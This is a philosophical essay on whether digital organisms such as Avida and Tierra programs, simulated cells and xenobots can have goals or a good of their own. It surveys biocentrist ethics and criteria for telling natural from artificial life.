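Maturana and Varela treat autopoiesis as all or nothing, as Boden explains, so a system either produces itself or has already disintegrated. Autopoiesis alone would therefore give a system no way to respond to being nearly dead. To fill this gap, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added the requirement of *adaptivity* in 2005. The system must be able to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. He later added *precariousness*, which means that the processes that make up the system would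 run down without one another's support.

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to robots in 2009. They argued that sensors, motors and a body aren't enough to give a robot goals of its own. It would also have to produce and sustain itself, and regulate its behaviour so that it could keep doing so. They offered these conditions as design principles for engineers, so they did not rule out an artefact that met them.

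Jonas's fourth step doesn't follow directly from his third. A candle flame draws in wax vapour and air and goes out when either is lacking, yet nobody thinks it has a stake in burning. Requiring adaptivity would exclude the flame, which does nothing to find more wax. It is also doubtful that only perishable things have anything at stake. A person who became indestructible could still care about their friends, even though they would no longer need to work at staying alive. Jonas's argument is therefore most convincing about self-preservation. It doesn't rule out that a thing in no danger of decay could strive to grow or reproduce.

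### What a digital organism can lose

Another organism's offspring can destroy an Avida organism by overwriting its place in memory. An Avida organism can also lose its processor time, in which case it stops, but it would resume at its next instruction if it got processor time again a year later. A starved bacterium, by contrast, eventually falls apart because its proteins and membranes decay and it has no energy to replace them.

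In the most common type of computer memory, each bit is a tiny electric charge that soon leaks away, so circuits in the hardware have to rewrite it many times a second. These circuits remake the organism's "body", but the organism plays no part in this, and the circuits do the same for a spreadsheet. If someone disabled the organism's copying loop, the rest of its code would not decay. The organism can be destroyed, as a pebble can, but it isn't precarious in Di Paolo's sense.

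Programs in Tierra are in slightly more danger from bit flips. Tierra also deletes programs sooner when they make errors, so what a program does affects how long it lasts. But the ancestor program Ray wrote could not repair itself.

Our ability to pause programs is not enough reason to dismiss them all. Boden allows that a spore would not be dead even if freezing stopped its metabolism completely, provided that its metabolism could restart in suitable conditions. Maturana and Varela disagree, and count any interruption of autopoiesis as death. The spore differs from the Avida organism in that it must feed itself or die once it has thawed and germinated.

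Patterns in Lenia are more precarious than Avida organisms. Their cells fade when neighboring values are too high or too low, so the parts of a pattern depend on one another to last, much as Di Paolo's definition requires. The most robust of Hamon and colleagues' patterns also recover their shape after a collision, which resembles a simple kind of adaptivity. But these patterns have no needs, because a pattern crossing an empty grid takes nothing in and uses nothing up, so it can't run short of anything.

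A much older model also includes need. Boden describes in detail a cell that Milan Zeleny simulated on a grid in 1977. A catalyst turns particles of "substrate" into links, which form a closed membrane. Links sometimes disintegrate, but free links inside the cell can fill the gaps. The membrane lets substrate in and keeps the catalyst from drifting out. The cell therefore depends on supplies from outside, and it lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding its boundary. Gaul (2025) has since extended the theory of autopoiesis to a broader class of cellular automata.

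Jonas's followers may object that the hardware still maintains the grid on which all this happens. But a bacterium also depends on things it doesn't maintain, such as the stability of its atoms. It matters more whether the hardware preserves the organism itself or only the conditions in which the organism can preserve itself. The hardware preserves an Avida organism's code, but it doesn't preserve the membrane of Zeleny's cell, and it keeps updating the grid in the same way after the membrane has fallen apart. The objection is therefore strong against Avida and much weaker against Zeleny's cell.

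Zeleny did not think that his cell was alive, and neither did Maturana and Varela, because its self-production doesn't take place in physical space. A bacterium has to do physical work to resist decay, but a computer does about the same work whether the simulated membrane holds or breaks. As a simulation of a biological cell, then, the model is in the same position as Harnad's solar system. Yet it is also an actual arrangement of stored values that disappears if its repairs fail, so it could be a realisation of something that maintains itself. Someone who thinks that striving requires physical work will deny that the model strives, while someone who requires only that a thing keep remaking itself or perish has a reason to take it seriously, although its "repairs" are so simple that they may involve no adaptivity.

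Engineers could also make programs more vulnerable by removing the protection that hardware gives them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2022 that future machines might use "mortal computation", in which what a system has learned depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. This would make a program mortal, but it wouldn't make it act to keep itself running.

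### Biological naturalism

A separate debate concerns whether *consciousness* requires living matter. In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025) and a 2026 essay for general readers in the magazine *Noema*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that it probably does. He takes the term *biological naturalism* from the philosopher John Searle and uses it for the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Brains evolved to regulate bodies and keep them alive, and Seth thinks emotion and the basic feeling of being alive grow out of this task. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

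In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine that there is only enough power to run either an AI that begs not to be switched off or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks. They hold that we may unplug the AI because it isn't a subject of experience. They distinguish the felt quality of experience, which vanishes under anaesthesia, from a deeper "experience" that continues even in dreamless sleep. This deeper kind is the process by which a living thing maintains itself against decay, and they define consciousness as its presence.

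This conclusion depends largely on how consciousness is defined. A bacterium also maintains itself, so it would count as conscious under this definition, but most people who wonder whether an AI is conscious want to know whether it feels anything. What Bekkers and Ciaunica describe seems closer to conation, particularly when they write that living systems exist by "valuing life and eluding death". Their reason for confining it to biological life comes from a metaphysical theory in which experience is the basic stuff of reality, so it gives readers who reject that theory little reason to exclude programs.

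Chalmers gives the best-known argument on the other side. Suppose a silicon circuit and a circuit of neurons interacted with the rest of the brain in exactly the same way but produced different experiences, say blue instead of red. We could install both in one person's head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change what the person saw from red to blue or back, but they would never notice, because the rest of their brain would work as before. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the material makes no difference to experience. Harnad (2012) replies in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it.

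Seth doubts that the swap is possible, since a neuron's signalling is closely tied to its metabolism and a chip that did everything a neuron does might need a metabolism too. He may be right about neurons, but this is only a practical obstacle unless those metabolic details contribute to experience, which is the point in dispute. In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru took a middle position, arguing that brains do compute, but in a way that their energy supply shapes at every level, so a conscious machine might need a new kind of hardware without having to be alive.

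Even if Seth is right, a program might still have purposes. Biocentrists think that a maple strives for water without feeling anything, so they could accept that software will never feel and still ask whether some of it strives. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues address purpose more directly in "Naturalizing relevance realization" (2024). They argue that an organism has to pick out what matters to it from unlimited possibilities, and can do so because it has to keep itself alive. An algorithm, they say, works within a set of possibilities that somebody has already defined.

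This describes most software well, but it describes evolved programs less well. Cicala and colleagues defined the possibilities in one sense, since they chose the machine language, but some lineages came to use register D even though the researchers had not designed any program to check it.

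## Can a goal that came from a designer be the organism's own?

The first program in Tierra copied itself because Thomas Ray wrote it to do so. Biocentrists have long used facts like this to exclude machines from moral consideration. They accept that a machine can work towards an end, but say the end belongs to the people who made or use the machine. If they are right, most computational lifeforms have no good of their own, because people supplied their goals.

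### Why biocentrists leave machines out

Taylor stated the objection most explicitly. In *Respect for Nature*, he called the goals of a machine "derivative" and those of a living thing "original". Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, quotes this passage and finds the same idea in Goodpaster. But Goodpaster stressed plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves", which concerns what plants do rather than where their tendencies came from. Varner excluded machines for a different reason. His definition of a biological function requires natural selection, which didn't produce the parts of a can opener.

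All of these reasons rule out a thermostat, so biocentrists who were thinking of ordinary machines did not need to choose between them. The choice matters for digital organisms, because an evolved program may have parts that helped its ancestors reproduce, as Varner requires, even though a person wrote the first of those ancestors and gave it its goal.

Moosavi finds Varner's reason unconvincing because Varner doesn't explain why natural selection should give a thing interests when deliberate selection does not. Varner's condition may also be too broad. Bedau has argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the requirements for natural selection, and nobody thinks clay has interests.

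### Two ways to borrow a purpose

John Basl finds it strange that philosophers who work hard to show that plants have ends deny that machines do, since nobody doubts that a computer's parts have purposes. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, he says that a thing has a teleo interest in whatever promotes its ends. For this to be more than a metaphor, the ends must not be arbitrary or just be somebody else's interests. A maple's ends meet both conditions because natural selection explains what its roots are for. Basl thinks that a designer's choices can explain what a machine's parts are for just as well.

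Taylor would object that a machine's ends are really somebody else's interests. Basl replies that this could mean two things. One is that the machine exists only because people have a use for it, which he calls *use derivativeness*. The other is that nobody can explain why the machine has its ends without mentioning people's intentions, which he calls *explanatory derivativeness*. He argues that a thing can be derivative in both ways and still have ends of its own.

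Crops are his example of use derivativeness. A field of corn exists because a farmer wanted corn, but a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned the field. Similarly, if people clear a forest and replant it, the new trees have the same interests as the trees of the same species that grew there before.

To address explanatory derivativeness, Basl imagines having a child and strongly influencing the child's choice of career. Nobody could fully explain what the child wants without mentioning the parent's intentions, but a promotion in that career would still benefit the child. Similarly, modern dogs are as they are partly because of what early humans wanted, and Basl thinks that many plants probably evolved in response to the intentions of other primates. A biocentrist who disqualified every end with such a history would have to disqualify the ends of these dogs and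 plants.

Basl concludes that biocentrists should accept the Comparable Welfare Thesis, which is that mere machines have teleo interests if plants and other non-sentient organisms do. A mere machine is one that lacks attitudes, so it can't like or mind anything. The thesis leaves open whether plants or machines actually have teleo interests, so people can use it to support opposite conclusions. Someone who finds it absurd that a toaster could have interests can conclude that a maple has none either, while a biocentrist can accept that both have them. Basl can easily accept that a toaster has such interests because he thinks they hardly ever matter in practice.

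His examples do not all support the thesis equally well. The child has a mind, and her wants may be her own because she feels them, whoever encouraged them. That reason doesn't apply to a program that feels nothing. Corn is a better comparison, but its wild ancestors were growing and setting seed before anyone farmed them. It therefore shows that people can use a thing without taking away the ends it already had, but not that they can give ends to something that had none.

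Synthetic organisms come closer to filling this gap. Basl and the philosopher Ronald Sandler have written about living things that biologists design much as engineers design artefacts. Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium from scratch, choosing every part. Acid would presumably harm it as it would any other bacterium. Moosavi reports that Basl and Sandler conclude that every kind of derivativeness that applies to artefacts also applies to some organisms.

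This is a good reason to think that a designer's involvement doesn't stop a thing from having a good of its own. The Comparable Welfare Thesis also requires that design can be enough to give a thing such a good. The bacterium might have one because it feeds, grows and repairs itself, and a toaster does none of these things.

Conation is also narrower than having teleo interests. A corkscrew's end is to pull corks, which doesn't benefit the corkscrew, so the corkscrew would lack conation even if that end were its own. A self-copying program is unusual among artefacts because its programmer gave it the end of making more of itself.

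### Who benefits when the parts work?

Moosavi defends Taylor by giving "derivative" a third meaning. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function. Moosavi argues that we single out this effect because it is the one that serves us. Without any connection to human ends, the car would have the same abilities, but none of them would be a function, and the car could not fail at anything. So people cause the car to have its purpose, and their ends are also part of what makes it a purpose.

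A heart also has several effects. It pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping benefits the animal. Moosavi builds an argument on this contrast:

1. Living organisms are functionally organised.
2. To say that something has a function is to assume that someone or something benefits when it works.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts don't depend on the interests of anyone outside the organism.
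4. The organism itself must therefore be what benefits from them.
5. Therefore every living organism has a good of its own.

The third step fails for cars but holds for Merino sheep, even though people bred them for their wool. Providing wool for textiles is a function that depends on us, but the functions of the sheep's legs and heart don't.

The second step is the controversial one. Many philosophers of biology want to explain functions entirely through causes and history, without mentioning benefit. Moosavi replies that causes and history alone never show that anything is good for anything. In an example of Bedau's, a stick floating down a river catches on a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. But making backwash is not the stick's goal and does not benefit it.

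Moosavi doesn't discuss digital organisms, and it is hard to say how the argument applies to them. Some Avida organisms evolved the ability to perform the logical operation EQU. Nobody needed their answers, because Avida must already be able to work out the correct answer to check theirs. The researchers benefited from the experiment, but an organism that performed EQU gained energy, which it used to copy itself. In this respect, EQU is more like a sheep's digestion than a car's transport of people. A sceptic can still say that the code has a function only as part of an experiment. Moosavi's argument can't refute this, because it starts from functions we already recognise and works out what they commit us to. Moosavi acknowledges that it can't independently establish which things have interests.

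### A living cell without ancestors

A different problem arises for biocentrists who base interests on natural selection. The philosopher Sune Holm imagines Arto, an artificial cell that can sustain itself and reproduce but has no other task. Arto seems to have an interest in its membrane continuing to filter. But it has no interests on Varner's definition, because natural selection didn't shape its parts. Holm concludes that we should base interests on self-maintenance instead, so that whatever helps a thing maintain itself is in its interest, regardless of the thing's origin. *Organism and Artifact?* makes a similar case about "Paley organisms", living systems produced by intelligent design rather than natural selection or a cosmic coincidence.

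In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl agrees that Varner's definition fails but thinks a smaller change can repair it, which is to accept that design, as well as natural selection, gives parts their purposes. On this view, Arto's membrane is for filtering because its designer chose it to filter. Basl points out that Holm's alternative may imply that candle flames and hurricanes have interests, since they also maintain themselves for a time.

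Basl's repair creates a problem of its own, because it makes an organism's good depend on what its designer intended. Suppose a designer wanted a poison detector and built a cell just like Arto to burst on contact with a certain toxin. Bursting would then be one of the cell's ends, so the toxin that destroyed it would be good for it in that respect. If the designer of an identical cell had never thought about the toxin, bursting would only harm that cell, yet the difference seems to lie more in the designers than in the cells.

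An *instant organism* comes into existence by pure chance, without design or selection. On Basl's account it has no teleo interests, which he thinks is less strange than it sounds. A dog that appeared by chance would still have psychological interests, so torturing it would still be wrong. For interests that don't depend on a mind, Basl borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, who argued that if winged lions suddenly appeared, we could not tell what their wings were for without knowing something about their history. In Basl's own example, someone searching a box of gears throws some over their shoulder, and the gears happen to land arranged as a clock. Basl says that this isn't a clock, and that leaving it unwound frustrates no end.

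He is probably right about the gears, because people use clocks to tell the time, and nobody has used this one that way. A maple that appeared by chance seems different. It would take up water, heal its wounds and wither in a drought whether or not anyone had a use for maples. Basl could reply that these are only things it does, not things it is supposed to do. But then a drought that did the same damage to this maple and to an identical ordinary one would be bad only for the ordinary one.

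### The argument from evolutionary teleology

Philosophers have also used the lack of ancestors as an argument against creating artificial organisms in the first place. Douglas and colleagues set out a version of it, which they call the argument from evolutionary teleology, in order to criticise it:

1. The function of an organism's part is the effect for which natural selection favoured that part.
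2. Natural selection has not shaped artificial organisms, so it is uncertain what would count as their functioning well.
3. An organism has an interest in functioning well, so it is uncertain what interests artificial organisms have.
4. An organism's interests give others moral reasons to protect them, so it is uncertain what protection artificial organisms deserve.
5. People may therefore underestimate this protection and treat artificial organisms wrongly.
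6. This risk weakens the moral case for creating them.

Someone might object to the second step that the maker decides what counts as functioning well, as with a calculator. Douglas and colleagues answer with an artificial chimpanzee. A scientist builds an embryo solely to produce a subject for medical experiments, and it grows into an animal with the characteristics of a typical chimpanzee. If the scientist's purpose decided what counts as functioning well, the animal would be functioning well when it was docile and a good model of human disease, which is hard to believe.

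We could judge it by the standards for ordinary chimpanzees instead, but it isn't clear why the ancestry of other animals should matter to this one. The less an artificial organism resembles anything that evolved, the less such a comparison helps. A digital organism may have no natural relative to be compared with.

Douglas and colleagues first object that the principles in steps 1, 3 and 4 together imply that even bacteria deserve moral protection, which most people would find unacceptable. Biocentrists already accept this implication, so the objection gives them no new reason to abandon the argument. A defender could restrict the third or fourth principle to higher organisms, such as conscious ones, but the argument would then no longer apply to simple artificial organisms.

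Their examples about people are harder for biocentrists to dismiss. Evolution may have favoured brains that produce hostility towards outsiders. If so, the argument implies that people have an interest in keeping this hostility, and that others have a moral reason to protect it. Life support also preserves some functions of a brain-dead patient's body, so the patient would have an interest in receiving it even after refusing it in advance. A biocentrist could say that other considerations outweigh these interests. But it would be surprising if people had such interests at all, and the argument implies that they do only because it treats whatever selection favoured as good for the individual.

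Douglas and colleagues then imagine a "swamp person", who arose by chance from the primordial soup but is otherwise just like an ordinary person. If we learned that someone we knew was a swamp person, we would hardly conclude that they had lost their interests or rights. The argument also applies to genetically modified organisms. People make these deliberately too, at least in the final steps, so it is equally uncertain what would count as their functioning well.

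They conclude that an organism's moral status depends on what it is like and not on its genealogy. If they are right, a digital organism's lack of natural ancestors doesn't count against it. But in place of genealogy they mainly offer mental capacities, which a digital organism may not have. The swamp person has such capacities, which may be the only reason the example is so convincing. Basl can agree about the swamp person, just as he does about the dog. To show that ancestry doesn't matter for things without minds, we need a case like the chance maple, where people's intuitions are less firm.

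### When people do the selecting

These arguments assume that a newly made organism has no history of selection. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, rejects this assumption. Even if a team made a glowing artificial cell on the first attempt, they would have followed published instructions for an earlier cell, which was developed by trial and error. People copied the versions that worked and dropped the rest. The new cell therefore has something like ancestors, although the information reached it through academic papers and human minds instead of DNA.

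One objection is that people did the selecting. Kingma replies that human selection is a form of natural selection. Holstein cows produce far more milk than their calves need, and people protect and breed them for it, which has made them very successful. Nectar similarly benefits a flower by attracting bees. If bees claimed that nectar had only the function they had bred into it, we would not be convinced.

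A second objection is that the earlier cells didn't physically produce the new one. Kingma answers with the example of seedless watermelons, which have no offspring. Growers make each generation by crossing two varieties that do have seeds. Seedless watermelons continue to exist because people liked earlier ones and knew how to make more. Soldier ants don't descend from earlier soldiers either, but their traits persist because earlier soldiers helped their queens reproduce.

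Kingma concludes that the functions of artefacts and organisms lie on a continuum. This supports the idea that a newly made cell has functions of its own, but it doesn't distinguish the cell from a car, since every car's design also draws on the successes and failures of earlier cars. Kingma leaves open whether the functions of lifeless artefacts are biological too.

The argument applies readily to evolution inside a computer. A fitness function that rewards EQU shapes the evolution of an Avida population roughly as bees shape the evolution of flowers. People chose the reward, but it became part of the conditions in which the programs reproduced.

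### Three programs

The accounts imply different answers for three programs: the ancestor that Ray wrote for Tierra, the Avida organism that evolved to perform EQU, and the first self-copier to appear in a soup of random code.

Ray's ancestor program is the most like an ordinary machine of the three. Its goal is derivative in Taylor's sense, and it has no ancestors of its own from which it could get functions in Varner's sense. Basl would say it has ends anyway, because being designed is enough to have them. By Kingma's argument, it would also have functions if, like most programs, it built on earlier drafts or software.

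People supplied the Avida organism's goals, but selection has preserved its ability to copy itself and built up its code for EQU. Basl allows for such cases, noting that designers can give things ends by setting up a process that imitates natural selection, as people sometimes do in computer simulations.

Nobody designed the first self-copying program in the random soup, so it could not have got a goal from a designer, although people did choose a programming language that made copying easy. It also has no history of selection, so on Basl's view it has no ends, just like the gears that fell into the shape of a clock. Only its descendants could acquire ends, through selection.

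| Whose account | Ray's ancestor | Evolved Avida organism | First copier from random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | No, its goal is derivative | Disputed, since people supplied the first goal and the reward | Not derivative, if it has a goal at all |
| Varner | No, it has no history of natural selection | Yes for copying, if selection in a computer counts as natural; less clearly for EQU | No, but its descendants could |
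| Basl | Yes, through design | Yes, through selection that people set up | No, but its descendants could |
| Kingma | Yes, if it built on earlier versions | Yes | No, but its descendants could |
| Holm | Doubtful, since it does not maintain itself | Doubtful for the same reason | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Moosavi | Only if copying benefits the program and not just Ray | Only if copying benefits the program and not just the researchers | Only if copying benefits the program, since nobody else has a use for it |

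Taylor and Varner both wanted to exclude machines, but their tests give different results for the random copier. It does best on Taylor's test because nobody made it, but it fails Varner's because selection had not acted on anything it came from. A biocentrist who uses both tests together will exclude it, but not because it is artificial.

Varner's account also has the strange implication that the evolved Avida organism may have a biological interest in copying itself, while Arto, a living cell that feeds and repairs itself, has no interests. Varner could avoid this by saying that his definition covers only the parts of organisms and that a program isn't an organism. But that would exclude the program because it isn't alive, and he would still have to explain why Arto, which is alive, has no interests.

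This result is a good reason to doubt that selection is the only source of ends. If conation is an inner directedness, it should depend on how a thing is organised now. A history of selection can explain how the thing came to be organised that way and be evidence that its behaviour is no accident, but Arto's activity would be the same without one. On this view, a program can't be faulted for having a designer, and a long evolutionary history doesn't make up for a lack of self-maintenance. Zeleny's simulated cell would then have a better claim to conation than the Avida organism because it keeps rebuilding its own membrane, even though a person wrote its rules and it has no ancestors.

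## Can a principled line be drawn between natural and artificial life?

Someone could accept that a designed program has goals of its own and still say that it has less moral value than a nettle because it is artificial. To assess this claim, we need to know what makes a living thing artificial. Philosophers have proposed at least four criteria, based on what drives a thing's activity, whether people designed it, what it descends from, and what its makers started with. A wild wolf is natural by all four, but they give different results for many of the organisms that people have altered or made.

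### Mill's two senses of "natural"

The word "natural" has more than one meaning, which is part of the difficulty. In *On Nature*, the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two. In the first sense, nature is everything that exists and happens, together with the powers that make it happen. People are part of nature in this sense, and so is whatever they make. A ship floats for the same reason an uprooted tree does, and a shipbuilder only moves things to places where their own properties take effect. In the second sense, nature is only what happens without people's deliberate involvement.

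A digital organism is natural in the first sense, but so is everything people make. Anyone who answers a critic of artificial life by saying that everything is natural has switched to this sense, while the critic was using the other.

The second sense separates some things from others, but crudely. Parents often conceive a child deliberately, and nobody calls the child artificial. *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology*, by Lei, Peng and colleagues, also points out that this sense would make cooking and writing poetry unnatural. A useful criterion has to specify which kinds of human involvement matter, or use something other than human involvement.

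### An inner source of change

The oldest criterion is whether a thing has within itself a source of motion and rest. Aristotle, in *Physics*, counts animals, plants and simple substances such as earth and fire as natural because they do. A bed or a coat has "no innate impulse to change". A bed rots because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would grow into more wood, not another bed, whereas people are born from people.

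The source of change must also belong to the thing because of what it is. A doctor who cures himself has the source of the cure within him, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor.

Aristotle adds that no artefact contains the source of its own production. An oak grows by itself and came from another oak, so it makes little difference whether we ask what drives its growth or what produced it. The two questions have different answers for a bacterium assembled by a biologist in a laboratory, which would feed and divide by itself but owe its existence to the biologist.

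### Absence of human design

Modern environmental philosophers have mostly focused on whether a thing was made by humans. Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, quotes the philosopher Keekok Lee, who defines a natural thing as one that does not result from deliberate human intervention, design and creation. It must also begin, continue and cease to exist "entirely independent of human volition and manipulation".

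The American philosopher Eric Katz thinks design matters because people make artefacts for a purpose. We judge artefacts by how well they serve that purpose, whereas we can appreciate a natural thing for an existence that has nothing to do with our purposes. Lee worries about technologies that replace natural things with artificial ones, which she thinks is worse than polluting them. She accepts that farmers shaped plants and animals long before anyone knew about DNA, but holds that genetic engineering gives people so much more control that its products are artefacts to a far higher degree.

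The second part of Lee's definition is very strict. A wolf that is alive only because of a hunting ban fails it, because the wolf's continued existence depends on human volition. Lei and colleagues report a similar objection by de Graeff and colleagues, who argue that if nature must be free of human influence, many national parks are not nature, and there may be no nature left anywhere.

### Unbroken descent

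Preston thinks that Lee was right to worry about artificial organisms but drew the line in the wrong place. He doubts that a difference in how much control people have can carry so much moral weight, when laboratories and farmyards both change inherited material on purpose. He proposes to look at ancestry instead:

1. Natural selection works by modifying organisms that already exist and can survive. Charles Darwin called this descent with modification.
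2. Breeders do much the same, which is why Darwin learned so much from people who kept pigeons.
3. Genetic engineers also start with a living organism. Even a tobacco plant that glows because of firefly genes comes from a long line of viable plants.
4. A biologist who builds a genome from scratch, out of standard pieces of DNA, does not modify any existing genome.
5. Such an organism therefore has no chain of viable ancestors that links it to the 3.6 billion years of evolution before it, and is more thoroughly artificial than anything that breeders or genetic engineers have produced.

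Preston offers this argument to people who already value the connection with evolutionary history, and whether they are right to value it is a separate question.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Preston writes that the products of synthetic biology borrow no genetic function from evolved genomes, but Schyfter (2012), in *Technological biology*, observes that synthetic biologists mostly modify or mimic existing organisms and biological materials. If an engineer copies a stretch of DNA from a bacterium because it works there, the new genome depends partly on that bacterium's evolution.

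The first living cell on Earth is also a counterexample, since it had no viable ancestors but was surely natural. To classify synthetic bacteria as artificial without doing the same to that cell, Preston would have to say that an organism is artificial when it lacks natural ancestors because of people. That is a sensible amendment, but it means that ancestry alone does not separate natural from artificial life.

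### Construction from non-living parts

Douglas and colleagues also exclude breeding and genetic modification, but based on the starting materials. They define an organism as artificial if a person, or another natural rational being, had all its core elements built to specification from chemically simple, non-living components, or if it descends from organisms made this way.

They arrive at this definition by asking why people found synthetic life alarming. Scientists were starting with lifeless chemicals, which was new. Farmers have been specifying what organisms should be like since the Agricultural Revolution, so that cannot have been the reason for the alarm.

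An artificial organism need not be a new kind of thing. A perfect copy of a wild bacterium would be artificial if someone had built it from simple chemicals. The definition concerns only how the organism was *initially* built, because living things replace their own parts and would otherwise gradually stop being artificial. Descendants are artificial too, however many generations later, because Douglas and colleagues see the lineage as one continuous process that began with an act of creation. For sexual species they mention only descent from an artificial pair, so the definition does not settle whether the offspring of one artificial and one natural parent would be artificial.

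### A cell with a synthetic genome

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that they had made the first bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome. They built a slightly altered version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* from simple chemicals and put it into a bacterium of a related species whose own genetic material they had removed. The resulting cell grew and reproduced.

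If an inner source of change is enough to make something natural, the cell is natural, because it feeds and divides by itself. It is artificial by Lee's definition. Douglas and colleagues leave its status open because the researchers synthesised only the genome. Many biologists would also count other structures as core elements of the cell, since they are crucial to its development and stability.

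Two years before the announcement, Preston held that a bacterium whose DNA came from synthetic biology would not descend from a chain of viable organisms. This is true of the Venter Institute's DNA, but the rest of the original cell came from an ordinary bacterium, and the researchers took nearly all of the genetic sequence from a natural one. Douglas and colleagues agree that the natural genome was never physically passed on to the synthetic one, but they accept that the second derives from the first as information. If descent can pass through information, as Kingma argued about artificial cells built from published instructions, then the synthetic cell's line of descent is unbroken even though its DNA was made in a laboratory.

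### Xenobots

A xenobot is a tiny living machine made of frog cells. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj explain in *Consider the Xenobot* that a computer program generates designs and repeatedly improves them based on how well they perform a task in simulation. Researchers then build the best designs from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. Xenobots can move through water and heal after damage, and a later version could also make copies of itself.

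The Venter Institute's cell has a familiar bacterial form but manufactured DNA, whereas a xenobot consists of living frog cells in a shape that no frog has ever had. Under both Preston's criterion and that of Douglas and colleagues, a xenobot is natural, because its cells descend from frogs without a break and nobody made them from lifeless chemicals. Under Lee's definition, it is clearly artificial, because people set out to make it and had a computer design its body.

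Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj use the xenobot to argue that some machines deserve moral consideration. They first say that even a very strict environmental philosopher would be satisfied by an individual that is alive and pursues biological goals such as preserving or copying itself. They later add that the individual must be natural and have come into existence without human intervention. The xenobot fails this added condition, and they call it an artefact themselves. Their case therefore depends on persuading environmental philosophers to drop the naturalness requirement, and the xenobot's lifelike abilities alone will not do that.

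They conclude that it would be wrong, without a good reason, to stop a xenobot from moving, healing or copying itself. The same reasoning might extend to digital organisms, although Hoły-Łuczaj argued in earlier work that digital artefacts have no morally relevant interests because nothing can damage their physical integrity. That argument is doubtful for an individual Avida organism, which another program's offspring can destroy by overwriting it.

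### Programs that evolved and programs that nobody wrote

The Avida organism that evolved to perform the operation EQU has no natural ancestors, so it is artificial by Preston's criterion. It is also artificial by Lee's, because people wrote its first ancestor, chose the rewards and kept the computer running. The definition by Douglas and colleagues refers to chemical components, so strictly it does not cover programs. If we let "components" include computer instructions, the hand-written ancestor and all its descendants are artificial, however much the descendants have changed.

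This has the odd consequence that two identical programs could differ in whether they are artificial. Suppose one Avida population starts with the hand-written ancestor and another with a self-copier that LaBar and colleagues found among random strings. If the same program appeared in both after long evolution, it would be artificial only in the first, because nobody specified the random string that started the second.

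Langton, in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, treats descendants in the opposite way. He distinguishes two senses of "make". A carpenter makes a table by assembling parts, and the table's purpose comes from the carpenter. A bacterium makes another bacterium by growing and dividing, and the new one's purpose is its own. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in the late 1940s that people could make machines in the first sense that would then make more of themselves in the second. Langton infers that people could use artificial means to start a line of *natural* life that could acquire its own purposes as it evolved.

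The first copier to arise in a soup of random code is the hardest case. Nobody designed it, so it passes the first part of Lee's definition, but it fails the second because it exists only while people keep the computer running. Like the first cell on Earth, it has no natural ancestors. It came from lifeless components but not to anyone's specification, so it is not artificial by the definition of Douglas and colleagues, and neither is the "swamp person" they imagine arising by chance.

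Aristotle's criterion does not settle whether any program is natural or artificial, because it is unclear where the source of a program's activity lies. An Avida organism copies itself because of its particular instructions and stops if someone disables one it needs, so its copying is more like an oak's growth. The chip that stores it gets warm whatever program is running, which is more like the rotting of a bed. But the processor carries out every instruction, so a critic can say that the source of the activity is in the computer, not the program.

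| Case | Aristotle: inner source of change | Lee: no human design | Preston: unbroken descent | Douglas and colleagues: built from non-living parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Natural | Artificial to a low degree, through breeding | Natural | Not artificial |
| Genetically modified maize | Natural | Artificial to a high degree | Natural | Not artificial |
| Venter Institute's cell | Natural, although its genome had an outside maker | Artificial | Artificial, unless copied information counts as descent | Depends on whether the genome is the only core element |
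| Xenobot | Natural | Artificial | Natural | Not artificial |
| Evolved Avida organism | Natural if its activity is its own and not the computer's | Artificial | Artificial | Artificial, if instructions count as components |
| First copier from random code | Natural on the same condition | Undesigned, but dependent on people | No natural ancestors, but nor did the first cell have any | Not artificial, since nobody specified it |

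### A category between organisms and machines

If synthetic organisms fit poorly as either natural or artificial, they may belong to a category of their own. Hoły-Łuczaj and Blok propose a third category of "hybrids" beyond nature and technology. Coyne's *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology* (2019) develops the idea in more detail, starting from Aristotle and Hans Jonas.

Coyne distinguishes two kinds of purpose. A chair's purpose is *transcendent*, which here means only that it comes from outside the chair, from its designer. An organism's purpose is *immanent*, meaning that it comes from the organism itself, which builds and maintains itself through metabolism and behaves in ways that help it stay alive. A synthetic organism has both kinds of purpose, because it maintains itself, but in ways its designers have largely chosen.

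How much of an artificial cell its designers choose depends on the method. "Top-down" methods insert selected genetic material into existing cells. "Bottom-up" methods, which Coyne described in 2019 as not yet feasible, would build whole cells from materials such as proteins. A bottom-up cell would be almost entirely subject to human design, but it would probably mutate and age, and its descendants might become something its designer never intended.

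Coyne concludes that synthetic organisms differ in kind from machines and from natural organisms, but only in degree from genetically modified ones. This is hard to maintain because he places bred animals on the same scale, so a synthetic bacterium differs only in degree from a dog too. If it also differs in kind from a wolf, then the boundary between kinds falls between wolves and dogs, and dogs belong in the same category as the synthetic bacterium. Coyne could accept this, since people have shaped the dog and not the wolf. But it would then be misleading to call synthetic life "a kind of its own", because the category would include every farm animal.

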